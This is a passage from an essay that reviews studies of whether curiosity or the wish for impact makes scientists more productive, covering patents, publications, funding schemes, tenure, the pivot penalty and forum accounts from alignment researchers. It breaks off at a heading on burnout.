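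The result for salary doesn't fit the expectation that money spoils good work. Part of it seems to come from the employers, since some companies may pay inventors for patents and attract people who like money. When Sauermann and Cohen compared scientists within the same company, the coefficient for salary fell by almost half, while the one for challenge and independence fell by only about a sixth. They didn't measure whether pay reduced anyone's curiosity, so their study doesn't test the undermining effect, but it does show that wanting a good salary is compatible with being inventive.

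Longer hours don't seem to explain why curious people applied for more patents. The model predicted 87 percent more applications for someone who worked 59 hours a week than for someone who worked 40, but taking hours into account hardly changed the figures for the motives. Sauermann and Cohen conclude that motives mainly affect what they call the character of effort, such as which projects people choose and how intensely they think, rather than its quantity. That fits the finding of Cerasoli and colleagues that interest matters more for the quality of work than for its quantity. But Sauermann and Cohen reached their conclusion by elimination, and the only other channel they could test was contact with outside scientists, measured by whether people went to conferences. It didn't explain the pattern either.

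The 19 percent gain for challenge and independence comes to only 0.7 of a patent application in five years for the average scientist, against a standard deviation between scientists of 8.1. The simple correlations of patent applications with challenge and independence were .05 and .06, below the .10 that psychologists call small. A few very prolific inventors also account for some of the gain, which shrank to about 12 percent when Sauermann and Cohen left out the 2.3 percent of people with more than 20 applications.

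### Papers by American professors

In February 2020, Stupnisky, Larivière and colleagues surveyed 651 faculty members in science, engineering and the social sciences for *Predicting Research Productivity in STEM Faculty* (2022). The faculty members worked at ten American universities in the second tier of research activity, where people often combine heavy teaching with pressure to publish. They rated how well a set of statements described why they did research. The statements covered the motives of self-determination theory, for example "It is enjoyable to engage in research" (intrinsic), "My research is important to me" (identified), "I would feel guilty not engaging in research" (introjected) and "Because I am paid to produce research" (external).

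Stupnisky and colleagues measured output using Web of Science, an index of academic journals. They counted each person's papers over the three years before the survey and the citations to those papers, and checked CVs to exclude papers by other people with the same name. Each person averaged 7.75 papers and 27 citations.

Answers about enjoyment and importance were so closely correlated that the team combined them into one score for autonomous motivation. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 11.63 percent more papers and 22.57 percent more citations, or about 0.8 of a paper and five citations over three years for a typical faculty member. Being motivated by guilt or pay was not significantly associated with papers or citations.

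*Does Enjoyment, Guilt, and/or Rewards Motivate Faculty Research Productivity?* (2019) reports a similar survey of more than 1,800 American faculty members in all disciplines. Autonomous motivation again had the strongest connection with productivity. Once the other motives were held constant, guilt again had no connection with it, and working for rewards had a small positive one. But the faculty members reported their own number of publications, and self-reports can mislead. In the 2022 study, autonomous motivation had a correlation of .31 with how successful people thought they were, and of .18 with the number of their papers in the index. People who love research may overrate their success, or they may succeed in ways that the index doesn't record.

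Stupnisky and colleagues describe autonomous motivation as the strongest predictor of papers and citations, but the figures of 11.63 and 22.57 percent come from an equation with all the motives in it, where the connection fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is partly because the motives overlap. People who enjoy and value research seldom agree with another item in the questionnaire, that they don't know why they do it. With autonomous motivation as the only motive in the equation, the connection was significant, and the gains were about 17 percent for papers and 27 percent for citations. The share of a person's contract set aside for research also had a slightly higher correlation with the number of papers (.20) than autonomous motivation did (.18), so having time to do research seems to matter about as much as wanting to do it.

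### Papers by European researchers

Svartefoss, Jungblut and colleagues, in *Explaining Research Performance*, did ask about curiosity and practical aims separately. They surveyed economists, cardiologists and physicists at universities in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between October 2017 and December 2018, and got 2,587 replies, a response rate of 26 percent. The question was what motivates or inspires people to do research. The team analysed three of the possible answers, which respondents rated from 1 to 5:

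- "Curiosity/scientific discovery/understanding the world" had an average rating of 4.70.
- "Application/practical aims/creating a better society" averaged 3.78.
- Progress in one's career averaged 3.01.

Ratings of curiosity and practical aims had a correlation of .01, so the researchers in this sample who cared more about being useful were no less curious than the others.

The team then used Web of Science to count each person's publications from 2011 to 2017. Because cardiologists publish far more than economists, it compared people only within their own field. It divided each field into thirds by productivity, and again by a citation measure that combined a person's total citations, their average relative to the field and year, and the share of their papers among the most cited tenth. Finally, it estimated how each motive changed a person's chances of being in the top or bottom third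 rather than the middle, holding age, gender, country and sources of funding constant.

They conclude that researchers with strong practical aims are more likely to be highly productive, but the appendix supports a weaker claim. These researchers were somewhat less likely to be in the bottom third than in the middle, though the difference barely counts as suggestive. They weren't clearly more likely to be in the top third than in the middle, and practical aims had no significant effect on citations.

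Curiosity had no significant effect on papers or citations, but the effect of career ambition was curved. Based on the published coefficients, people who rated their career ambition at about 3 out of 5 had the best chances of being in the top third for papers rather than the bottom third, and those who cared a great deal about their careers or not at all had worse chances.

All of these effects are small. The team reports how much better an equation predicts someone's group than the overall proportions alone would, on a measure where 0 means no better. The three motives together scored .01 for papers and .001 for citations. Adding age, gender, country and funding raised the scores to .09 and .03.

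### Why the answers differ

The three teams worked with different questions, outputs and dates.

| | Nearest question to curiosity | Nearest question to the impact motive | Output | Date of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauermann and Cohen | Challenge and independence in a job | Contribution to society in a job | Patent applications, about 1998 to 2003 | 2001 |
| Stupnisky and colleagues | Enjoyment of research, pooled with its importance | None | Papers and citations, three years to early 2020 | February 2020 |
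| Svartefoss and colleagues | Curiosity, discovery, understanding the world | Application, practical aims, a better society | Papers and citations, 2011 to 2017 | October 2017 to December 2018 |

The study of American professors doesn't compare curiosity with impact, so it can't contradict the other two studies. Its pooled score, like the relative autonomy index, doesn't distinguish Carla from Dev. Its questions about importance don't measure the impact motive either, since a mathematician may find a theorem important even if it will never help anyone.

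The European study's curiosity ratings vary too little to show clearly whether curiosity helps. Of the 2,040 people who rated curiosity, 1,561 gave it 5 out of 5, 376 gave it 4, and only 103 gave it 3 or less. Because of this ceiling effect, there are few scientists who reported low curiosity to compare with the rest. Ratings of practical aims did not have this problem, since they were spread over the whole scale.

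Each extra point for practical aims multiplied the odds of being in the top third for papers, rather than the bottom third, by about 1.17, and each extra point for curiosity multiplied them by about 1.23. The estimate for curiosity is not statistically significant, however, because its margin of error is about twice as wide. People also differ little on curiosity, so a point is a bigger step on that measure. Per standard deviation, the odds rise by about 12 percent for curiosity and 19 percent for practical aims. For citations, the factors were 1.14 for curiosity and 1.03 for practical aims, and neither was statistically distinguishable from 1. These data are compatible with curiosity mattering a good deal or not at all.

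Sauermann and Cohen's survey also had a ceiling effect, since at least half of their scientists gave challenge the top score. They dealt with this partly by adding independence, on which people differed more, and by using the number of patents instead of thirds. As a result, their score no longer measures only curiosity, because someone can want to be left alone at work without being curious.

The impact motive seemed to help a little with papers in Europe and not at all with patents in America. But the European survey combined application, practical aims and a better society in one answer, so an engineer who loves making things work and never thinks about who will use them would rate it highly. Sauermann and Cohen regret that they had no measure of the desire to solve practical problems, as distinct from the desire for challenge. An interest in practical problems may therefore go with more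 papers, whether or not the scientist also wants to help people. No one has tested this, but it would reconcile the two results.

### Which came first

In all three studies, at least some of the output came before the question about motives. The professors' papers came out in the three years before their survey, and almost all of the European papers came out before the survey or during its first months. The patent study covers more time after the question, but about three of its five years came before it.

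Here too, success may have produced the motive. A physicist who has published several papers that companies want to use may well report more curiosity and more interest in applications than one who started out equally curious but whose experiment failed.

Sauermann and Cohen compared the scientists' ratings in 2001 and 2003 to see whether success had changed their motives. They found that 77 percent had given challenge the same score both times. Scientists with more patents, or with a growing number of them, were no more likely than others to have changed their ratings. This is only partly reassuring, because a scientist who already rated challenge 4 out of 4 in 2001 couldn't rate it any higher after a success. Success might also have shaped scientists' motives in the first years of their careers, long before 2001.

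Two-fifths of the European sample qualified by publishing at least five papers in economics, or ten in cardiology or physics, between 2011 and 2016. The team left out the 16 percent of respondents for whom it found no publications. Some of them may have been curious people who had published nothing, or people who had lost interest long ago. The surveys also exclude everyone who had already left research. If fading interest makes people leave, as the previous section suggested it may, those who stayed will differ less in how interested they are, and a survey of them will understate how much interest matters.

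Sample size is another obstacle to repeating such a study on alignment researchers. A team would need about 240 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .18, as found for papers by American professors, and about 2,200 to detect one of .06, as found between independence and patents. A small survey that found no connection would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

### The wish to benefit others and the choice of partners

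More recent work has focused on whether the impact motive changes what scientists do, rather than how much they publish. Llopis and D'Este argue that earlier studies confused the issue by asking scientists why they do a specific thing, such as working with a company, so they asked why scientists do research at all. Three of their survey items measured the wish to benefit others, including contributing to society's needs and solving problems for people outside academia.

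They measured how often, between 2013 and 2015, scientists did joint research with partners outside universities and public institutes, such as companies, government bodies and charities. About 41 percent had done so at least once. Scientists whose wish to benefit others was one standard deviation stronger did roughly 7 percent more joint research. The same difference in intrinsic motivation was associated with roughly 4 percent less joint research, and the same difference in desire for promotion and recognition with roughly 2 percent less. These estimates control for how applied a scientist's research was, field, rank, number of publications and research team size.

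The effects are again small. With the three motives added, the equation explained 19.8 percent of the differences between scientists, up from 19.4 percent. The scientists were also reporting on earlier years, so working with outsiders may have strengthened their wish to help. Still, this is the only study here in which the two motives were linked to opposite behavior. Llopis and D'Este suggest that scientists who enjoy research for its own sake avoid outside partners because partners take up time and limit their freedom to choose topics.

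Joint research brings scientists together with the people who would use their work, which can help a researcher with a practical goal. Grant and Berry thought that the impact motive improves ideas by making people see a problem from the user's side. An alignment researcher who wants lie detectors to be useful would presumably be quicker to meet the engineer who would use them. One who is fascinated by a detector's failure on medical questions might put the meeting off, and not learn that nobody needs it to work on medicine. Llopis and D'Este measured only how often scientists collaborated, though, not whether the collaborations produced anything good.

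The effect was stronger for scientists who considered themselves good at networking, though it disappeared when Llopis and D'Este used a different statistical method. They had also expected that scientists with a strong wish to help would prefer charities and associations to companies, but their main analysis showed no such preference. If anything, the connection with companies was stronger.

Scientists who want their research to be useful may still dislike having to show in advance that it will be. Over 70 percent of the 885 biologists agreed at least somewhat that one can roughly estimate the future health benefits of a proposed piece of basic research. Many funders ask applicants to include a section on such benefits, but the biologists were much less inclined to believe that the section makes a project more likely to improve public health. Almost half thought that writing it takes too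 much time. More than 70 percent wanted funders to drop it for at least some grants. Among heads of laboratories, that share rose from less than half of those doing the least basic work to almost 80 percent of those doing the most basic.

Scientists would want shorter application forms anyway, so this doesn't show that the sections do harm. But Amabile's theory would predict it from repeated demands for proof. A group that works by backchaining could ask for the reasoning once, when a researcher chooses a problem, and then not ask again for a while.

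### Papers and patents as measures of depth

Suppose a researcher runs the lie detector on forty versions of the same model and publishes six papers in three years. A colleague spends the same three years finding out why the detector fails on medicine, and publishes one paper that changes how researchers think models store falsehoods. Counting papers over those three years favors the routine work six to one, or six to zero if the colleague needs a fourth year to finish.

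None of the three teams could avoid this problem, though each did something about it. Citations help, because people tend to cite work that they find useful. But Stupnisky and colleagues point out that people cite papers for many reasons, that a co-author who did little gets the same credit as the one who had the idea, and that the index misses work outside prominent journals. Citations also take time to accumulate, and many of the papers in their study had been out for only a year or two. Svartefoss and colleagues divided people into thirds, which limits the influence of a few extreme scores. But this also puts someone who wrote an extraordinary paper in the same group as everyone else in the top third, and they acknowledge that it may have hidden something interesting.

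Patents allow a slightly better test, since a company that licenses an invention or builds a product on it must think it has value. Sauermann and Cohen repeated their analysis using only patents that had been licensed or used in a product. Based on their coefficients, scientists whose desire for challenge and independence was one standard deviation stronger had about 28 percent more of these patents, compared with 19 percent more patent applications in general. The wish to contribute to society still had no significant effect. Curiosity may therefore matter more for valuable inventions than for routine ones, but the evidence is weak, because fewer than a quarter of the scientists had any licensed or used patents and the margins of error for the two figures overlap widely.

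These measures may also undervalue the work of scientists motivated by impact. *Growth of global science* (2026) rates researchers' ability to measure collaboration and publishing as medium, and their ability to measure the effects of science on society, the economy and policy as only medium to low. Scientists who want to be useful are aiming for the results that are hardest to measure. If one of them spends a year helping a hospital use a discovery, patients benefit but the year adds no publications. This affects curious scientists less, because much of what they want to do ends up in papers.

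Scientists may not define success the way people who measure it do. *Success in Science* (2026) observes that research on careers usually measures success by publications, citations and grants, and seldom asks scientists what they mean by it. The project surveyed more than 10,000 scientists in Poland and matched their answers to everything they had published to date. Such complete records would also let researchers check whether a motive goes with late, slow or rare achievements, which a window of three or five years can't show.

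"Impact" is just as ambiguous. Social Science Space's *Survey Finds Social Scientists Feel Unsupported in Seeking Societal Impact* (2025) notes that some people use the word for changes outside universities and others for citation counts. A researcher who claims to be motivated by impact could mean either, and the two can lead to quite different choices of problem.

In alignment, counting output would be even harder. Researchers in the field often publish on forums, company websites and preprint servers, and journal indexes leave out much of this work. Counting all of it would give a year's work the same weight as a post written in an afternoon. To compare curious alignment researchers with those who want impact, someone would have to read their work without knowing their motives and judge how good it was.

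## Scientists given more freedom or a new topic

The surveys couldn't show whether curiosity makes scientists productive or success makes them curious. Economists have studied scientists whose circumstances changed at a known date, such as a few biologists whose funder gave them years of freedom, or thousands of researchers who switched during a pandemic to a virus they had never studied. They compared these scientists with similar ones whose circumstances stayed the same. The comparisons can show what happens to people's work when they are free to follow their interests, and when they leave the subject they know. But the economists didn't ask the scientists about their motives, and they mostly judged the work by citations, which are a poor measure of depth.

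### Funding people for years at a time

Most biomedical scientists in the United States depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. To get its standard grant, the R01, a scientist proposes a project with specific aims, and after a few years reviewers decide whether to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, chooses scientists rather than projects and lets them decide what to study. Its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists it stops funding get time and money to wind down.

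Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and depended on NIH grants. They estimated from each scientist's record how likely the Hughes institute was to choose them, and gave more weight to the prize winners with a high chance. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, which cancels out any constant difference in talent.

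The Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the most cited 1 percent. They also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment. The table applies these increases to a hypothetical group of scientists with 100 papers.

| | On NIH grants | With a Hughes appointment |
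|---|---|---|
| All papers | 100 | 139 |
| Papers in the most cited 1 percent | 4 | 8 |
| Flops | 20 | 27 |

Azoulay and colleagues saw the extra flops as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks, because scientists who were simply on the rise should have had fewer. This is reasonable, but flops rose only about as fast as papers did, so a Hughes paper was no more likely to flop than a comparison paper. Its chance of being a great success was about 40 percent higher. This pattern could come from bolder projects or from more thorough work on similar problems. The study's evidence on topics is more direct. After the appointment, the keywords on the Hughes investigators' papers became more novel relative to those of the prize winners, and a wider range of journals cited the Hughes papers.

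Self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, which would explain why freedom helps. But freedom serves the impact motive as well as curiosity, since a Hughes investigator who starts to worry about malaria can switch to studying it. The study therefore supports letting scientists choose their topics, but provides little evidence about which motive should guide the choice.

It is also hard to know how much of the gain came from freedom. The institute's committees may have known things that no publication record shows, such as an exciting unpublished result, and some of the later successes may have come from those. The appointment brought money, a long horizon, feedback from eminent scientists and prestige, which attracts good students. In an interview with MIT News, Azoulay emphasised time and tolerance of failure: "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not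 be punished." The science-policy blog Nintil points out that an R01 now runs for five years, against seven for a Hughes appointment, and that NIH grantees already spend some of their money on other things they want to work on. If the two schemes differ less in freedom than they seem to, money and selection would explain more of the difference in results.

For someone leaving a field they love for one they think more important, the main lesson is that working conditions matter. A newcomer on a one-year fellowship who needs results to get the next one is in nearly the opposite position to a Hughes investigator, so a poor first year is weak evidence that they chose the wrong field.

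### Freedom with less money

A newer grant makes it easier to separate the effects of freedom from those of money. In 2016 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that funds much of its basic biology, made its first Maximizing Investigators' Research Awards, or MIRAs. According to the American Society for Cell Biology's *MIRA at three years*, applicants list no specific aims and instead describe the questions they want to explore and their achievements so far. The grants generally last five years, and NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* describes stability and flexibility as the means to more productive science. In return, scientists give up their other grants from the institute and take an average funding cut of about 12 percent, according to AAMC, the association of American medical schools.

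Robinson-Hamm (2022) reported in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* that established scientists with a MIRA were publishing significantly more papers a year than comparable scientists with R01s. Early-career scientists from the first MIRA cohorts also published more than their R01 peers, while those from later cohorts published at the same rate, perhaps because they had less time. So the gain from flexibility doesn't seem to depend on extra money.

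Part of the gap in publications may be selection, though, because MIRA reviewers look at past achievements and will tend to pick people who already publish a lot. The comparison may not have corrected for this if it used the same groups that NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes* describes, which the institute built to compare how often people apply for grants. The institute matched established scientists on race or ethnicity, gender, time since their first R01 and average funding, but not on how much they had published before, and it didn't match early-career scientists at all. MIRA holders also apply for fewer other NIH grants, and some of their extra papers may come from the hours they no longer spend on applications.

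When the first MIRAs came up for renewal in 2021, NIGMS renewed 86 percent of them and 45.3 percent of R01s, according to FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. Renewal depends on the reviewers' rules as well as on the work, so this isn't evidence of better science, but it does matter for persistence. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used earnings and tax records to follow the staff of laboratories that had a single R01. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the share of staff without a job in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent. A month's gap in funding is unrelated to how interested anyone is in the research or how much they think it matters, so some of what looks like lost motivation in a study of careers may be the result of late funding.

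Future comparisons of MIRA with R01s may be no better. Randolph (2026) notes in *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation* that by 2025 more than 70 percent of NIGMS's scientists with grants of this size had a MIRA. Those who still hold R01s are therefore becoming an unusual group. The institute would have learned more if it had chosen among qualified applicants by lottery at the start.

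Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants by lottery among applicants whom reviewers have shortlisted. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years and found no clear difference in papers or citations between winners and losers. This is the only randomised trial in this section, but 88 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the lottery tested the effect of winning a grant rather than of having more freedom. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants American agencies to run many more such experiments. It judges in *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) that most ideas for improving science funding still lack strong evidence.

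Freedom may also do more for some scientists than for others. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes an evaluation of European Research Council grants by Veugelers and colleagues. Early-career winners were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but there was no such difference among advanced researchers. The review also describes a Japanese study that compared competitive project grants with institutions' internal block funding. Project grants were associated with more novel work among high-status scientists and less novel work among low-status ones. A scientist without a reputation may have to propose something safe to win a grant, and most people who have just changed fields have no reputation in the new one.

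American reviewers seem to penalise risk as well. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) analysed renewals of more than 100,000 R01 grants from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far the investigator had moved from earlier work. On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. Scientists who move to a new area, whether out of curiosity or because it matters more, can therefore lose their funding even if they stay just as motivated.

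### What professors do with tenure

Tenure gives American professors a job for life, usually without a larger research budget. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 professors from five years before tenure to five years after it. After tenure, about two-thirds took up at least one new topic and about one-third dropped an old one. Nearly all kept at least one topic from before tenure.

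After tenure, professors' papers became more novel, in the sense of citing unusual combinations of earlier work, but fewer were hits, which Tripodi and colleagues defined as papers in the most cited 5 percent of their subfield and year. Among Hughes investigators, by contrast, novelty and success rose together. Unlike tenured professors, they eventually had to satisfy a panel, so freedom may work best with a distant deadline.

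The drop in hits may be partly a selection effect. The sample includes only people who won tenure, and a hit shortly before the decision improves their chances. Any group chosen just after a success will look worse on average over the next few years. Tripodi and colleagues also warn that their results are correlations, and they found that novelty rose gradually, with no sharp break at tenure.

Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic, papers on new topics were hits more often than later papers on old ones, but did worse than papers on old topics from before tenure. Starting a new topic can evidently help when an old line of work is running out. But these professors had time, salary and an old topic to fall back on, and few of them gave up their old topic as the newcomer gave up octopuses.

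### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied what happens when researchers move further from their earlier work. They measured the size of a pivot by comparing the journals a new paper cites, and how often it cites each one, with those cited in the researcher's earlier papers. The size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

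Suppose a biologist's earlier papers cite a neuroscience journal 30 times and an animal-behaviour journal 40 times. The biologist's next paper cites the animal-behaviour journal 30 times and a machine-learning journal 40 times.

similarity = (30 × 0 + 40 × 30 + 0 × 40) ÷ (50 × 50) = 0.48

pivot = 1 − 0.48 = 0.52

Each 50 is the length of one of the two lists, treated as an arrow in space, √(30² + 40²). If the new paper had cited only machine-learning journals, the pivot would have been 1.

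Hill and colleagues measured how far millions of papers were from their authors' earlier work. Of the closest papers, 7.4 percent were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of the furthest. Patents showed the same pattern, and the gap has grown over the past five decades. It also appears among papers by the same researcher, so it can't be explained only by weaker researchers changing topics more often.

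Someone who backchains can use these figures to estimate roughly when changing fields is worthwhile. Papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were about 3.4 times as likely to be hits as those furthest from it (7.4 ÷ 2.2). If only hits mattered, and the researcher wrote equally many papers either way, the move would be worthwhile only if a hit in the new field did more than 3.4 times as much good as one in the old field. Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI would put the ratio far above that. The calculation also assumes a constant penalty, but the pivot gets smaller with each paper the researcher writes in the new field, because those papers become part of the earlier work.

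### Moving because it matters

In 2020 many scientists changed topic because of what the new research might achieve, as alignment researchers do when they work backward from a goal. In the survey behind *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), a study of how the pandemic affected research, about 34 percent of the scientists said they had worked on COVID-related topics in 2020. Whether they did so depended mostly on their field. Many clinical and social scientists took up the subject, but few physicists did, so the scientists who responded to the urgency were mostly those who already had relevant expertise.

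Hill and colleagues found that scientists who wrote about COVID-19 moved unusually far from their earlier work. The subject attracted enormous attention, and papers about it were well cited on average. But the further scientists had moved, the less likely their paper was to be highly cited, as with other topics. An important problem can thus bring more citations to everyone who works on it, but newcomers are still at a disadvantage.

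The move into COVID research is the closest anyone has come to observing large numbers of scientists change fields to have an impact, but it is only loosely comparable to moving into alignment. The scientists who switched to COVID wrote papers in weeks and competed with virologists who had spent decades on related viruses. Someone entering a young field has fewer experts to compete with and can take a year to learn. Citations also don't measure any practical help that the newcomers to COVID research gave to hospitals.

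Other research on the NIH shows that the choice of measure can change which kind of funding looks more productive. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, a study of 98,648 NIH projects, found that outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, while the agency's own laboratories produced clinically relevant results more efficiently.

### Lost expertise or lost interest

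Hill and colleagues' data on the pivot penalty can't show that people do worse work after leaving a subject they love, because nobody knows which of the researchers who moved loved their old subject and which were glad to leave it. A person who changes field also loses expertise, contacts and reputation, and any of these losses could reduce citations. Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation for the COVID-19 scientists, who had good reason to care about their work.

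The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had one evaluator assess an earlier version of the paper (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The evaluator praised the data and the framework but wanted more on the benefits of pivoting (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and thought that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the penalty.

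If lost expertise is the main cause, people who change field before they have much of it should lose less. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American university. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different field. An average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent.

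Among those who enrolled, people who had changed field published about as much as the others, with about as many citations per paper and no more exceptional successes. But their graduation rate was 10.7 percent lower. If 20 percent of the remaining students in a programme would normally graduate in a given year, about 18 percent of those who had changed field would. So changing field early mainly delays graduation, which fits the idea that established scientists are set back by leaving their expertise behind.

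Xiang and colleagues think the drawbacks are probably larger than measured, because the university had already selected these students. They also suggest that a taste for novelty may lead people both to change fields and to leave programmes. If so, curiosity would not guarantee persistence, since people who are curious about many things may not finish what they start.

Contacts in the new field also seem to matter. Having a recommender from that field cut the admission penalty by about three-quarters, although the effect was statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures of distance. Someone moving into alignment from zoology, for example, may benefit more from an early project with an established alignment researcher than from another course in machine learning.

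### When staying is costly

Staying in a field one loves can also be a mistake. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists over 20 years. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and methods that most of these scientists had neglected soon took over the field. Scientists who stuck to their old topics kept publishing more papers than those who moved, but from 2013 their work had less impact. The scientists who had been most successful before the change adapted most slowly.

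This looks like the opposite of the pivot penalty, but the two findings fit together if the effect of switching depends on how useful the old expertise remains. Deep learning made much of the old expertise obsolete, while a machine-learning researcher who switched to it could keep their mathematics, programming skills and colleagues. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) reviews studies that disagree just as sharply. In one, larger changes of direction went with larger gains in citations, and in another, frequent switchers had fewer citations. According to a third, specialists do better when knowledge changes quickly, as after the collapse of the Soviet Union. New results from Soviet laboratories presumably gave specialists more to work with, whereas deep learning replaced what specialists knew.

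Bao and colleagues didn't ask why the successful scientists were slow to move. Some were probably protecting a reputation, and others may have found the older methods more beautiful. Neural networks were seen as lacking theoretical elegance, so researchers who cared about elegance had a good reason, by their own standards, to stay, but fewer people used their work as a result. Someone who moves for impact should expect a few years of weaker work, and can limit the loss by choosing a problem that still needs what they already know.

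## What alignment researchers report

Alignment researchers have written about their own motivation, mostly in forum posts and comments. Such accounts can describe what publication and grant records leave out, such as whether a scientist who changed fields missed the old one. Some researchers say that their curiosity shrank once everything they did had to help prevent a catastrophe, and others say that the goal keeps them interested. Most mix their own experience with advice to others. Their experience is weak evidence about motivation, and their advice is only as good as the arguments for it.

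### Urgent thinking and playful thinking

The newcomer who gave up animal behaviour for machine learning comes from *Please don't throw your mind away*, a dialogue Tsvi posted in February 2023. In the rest of the dialogue, Tsvi explains why the conversation worried him and distinguishes three kinds of thinking. The hypothetical examples below apply his distinction to the lie detector.

| Kind of thinking | What it is | Example |
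|---|---|---|
| Urgent and fake | Takes in little information, notices no contradictions and makes no predictions | Repeating a blog post's case for lie detectors whenever someone asks about them |
| Urgent and real | Starts from how one wants the world to go and works out how to bring that about | Working out which of the detector's failures would matter most to a developer, and testing for those |
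| Playful | Needs no justification of that sort | Wondering why the model handles false claims about rivers differently from false claims about capitals |

Tsvi counts backchaining, and science done because a plan calls for it, as thinking that is both urgent and real. But he claims that urgency often produces fake thinking, and that even real urgent thinking tends to crowd out play. People who join the field feel the urgency of everyone around them and rush through textbooks and blog posts. When something odd catches their attention, they let it go because the next page of the textbook seems more pressing. He argues that after enough interruptions the mind stops trying to play, much as a toddler would stop building towers if someone knocked over each one at the third block.

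He objects to backchaining only when it becomes the only way a person thinks, and his reasons should matter even to someone who cares only about alignment. He says play puts ideas into a form that combines more easily with other ideas. It also gives people practice in finding good questions, a skill they seldom get from studying what others recommend and one that a young field without settled methods badly needs. Finally, play sends researchers in different directions, whereas people who reason back from the same goal may all arrive at the same few problems.

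The newcomer objects that this sounds inefficient. Tsvi replies that play helps even someone who just wants to get through the syllabus. He likes to stare at a mathematical object until it begins to look strange, then change it or ask why it has to be this way. He thinks this makes the idea more useful to him elsewhere than finishing the exercises would. He also argues that many people work far below their capacity, so for them an hour of play needn't replace an hour of alignment research. This may be true of someone with energy to spare, but a researcher with a full-time job and small children has to choose between the two.

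By the end the newcomer agrees, and resolves to have more fun with mathematics in order to learn it more deeply. Tsvi despairs, because someone who has fun in order to reduce the risk from AI is still judging everything by its usefulness, which a six-year-old at play doesn't do. His advice is hard to follow because anyone who takes it up for the sake of alignment has already misunderstood it.

Tsvi's post contains very little testimony, only a pattern he sees among newcomers and one habit of his own. When he noticed that he had energy, he took it as a sign to sit down and think hard about alignment, instead of asking what he felt like doing. He expects this to lead to a rut but doesn't describe one. He also observes that people in the field advise newcomers to keep up their other interests, but get excited only when a newcomer describes a plan to stop AI from destroying the world. If he is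 right, some newcomers drop their interests to win approval, which is a different problem from caring too much about impact.

### What readers said in reply

One reader of Tsvi's post found it suspicious that all his examples of fun involved prestigious subjects such as mathematics and physics, when most people have fun playing sports, drawing or dancing. The reader worried that the post told people to follow their playful impulses only if the impulses were respectable. Tsvi answered that he had meant playful thinking, which is narrower than fun, and that his wording was probably to blame. He would find it sane to turn down a two-year surfing holiday because alignment was too urgent, but he would be alarmed if someone stopped thinking about a subject they were really curious about because they couldn't see how it helped.

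Another reader doubted that such play comes naturally. As a child, this reader rode bicycles without wondering how the gears worked, and learned to enjoy technical puzzles only as a teenager, from books in which clever people enjoyed them. Tsvi accepted that people can learn serious play from others, and even from a mentor's harsh criticism. This exchange gives a newcomer bored by machine learning a reason to keep at it for a while, as does Cerasoli and colleagues' suggestion that doing a dull task well may make it interesting.

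A reader who agreed with most of the post said that some people are suited to urgent thinking and can reasonably choose to play less. Tsvi agreed, and gave an example of how pressure might spread between two people. Alice wants to work very intensely. Bob feels he should match her, loses his own playfulness trying to, and then pushes her to slow down. If Bob could protect his own way of working, Alice could keep hers. On this view, the harm comes from copying someone else's intensity, and a person who is naturally intense may be fine.

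Several readers also described what had happened to them:

- One decided, after learning of the language model GPT-3, to devote the rest of their life to alignment. For about six months this person followed whatever was fun, and credits that period with most of what makes them useful as a researcher. They had since spent two years working mainly out of duty, and thought that it had eroded their productivity and judgement.
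- Another had their best ideas when they felt little guilt or obligation about impact. With impact in mind, they would ask after a few seconds whether an idea was useful, answer "probably not", and drop it, though good ideas often look unpromising at first.
- A third was intensely curious between the ages of 11 and 14, and then came to feel that all learning had to serve a goal. Wanting achievements to show other people, and fear of failing at puzzles, did damage too. Trying to force themselves to play made things worse.
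- A fourth disliked the post at first, and a year or two later recognised their own problem in it. This reader thought that Tsvi blamed deference to other people too much. Caring deeply about a goal was enough to make them screen every new idea for usefulness, until even the ideas that passed felt like obligations.

In the first three accounts, the researchers blame duty, guilt, or the need to look capable. Self-determination theory classes these as introjected motivation, which it predicts will wear people down. The first account is the most informative because the playful months came after the decision to work on alignment, so commitment to the goal didn't prevent curiosity at the start. The fourth is harder to reconcile with the theory because it describes someone who really cared about the goal and lost interest anyway.

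### Strohl and Shimi on burnout

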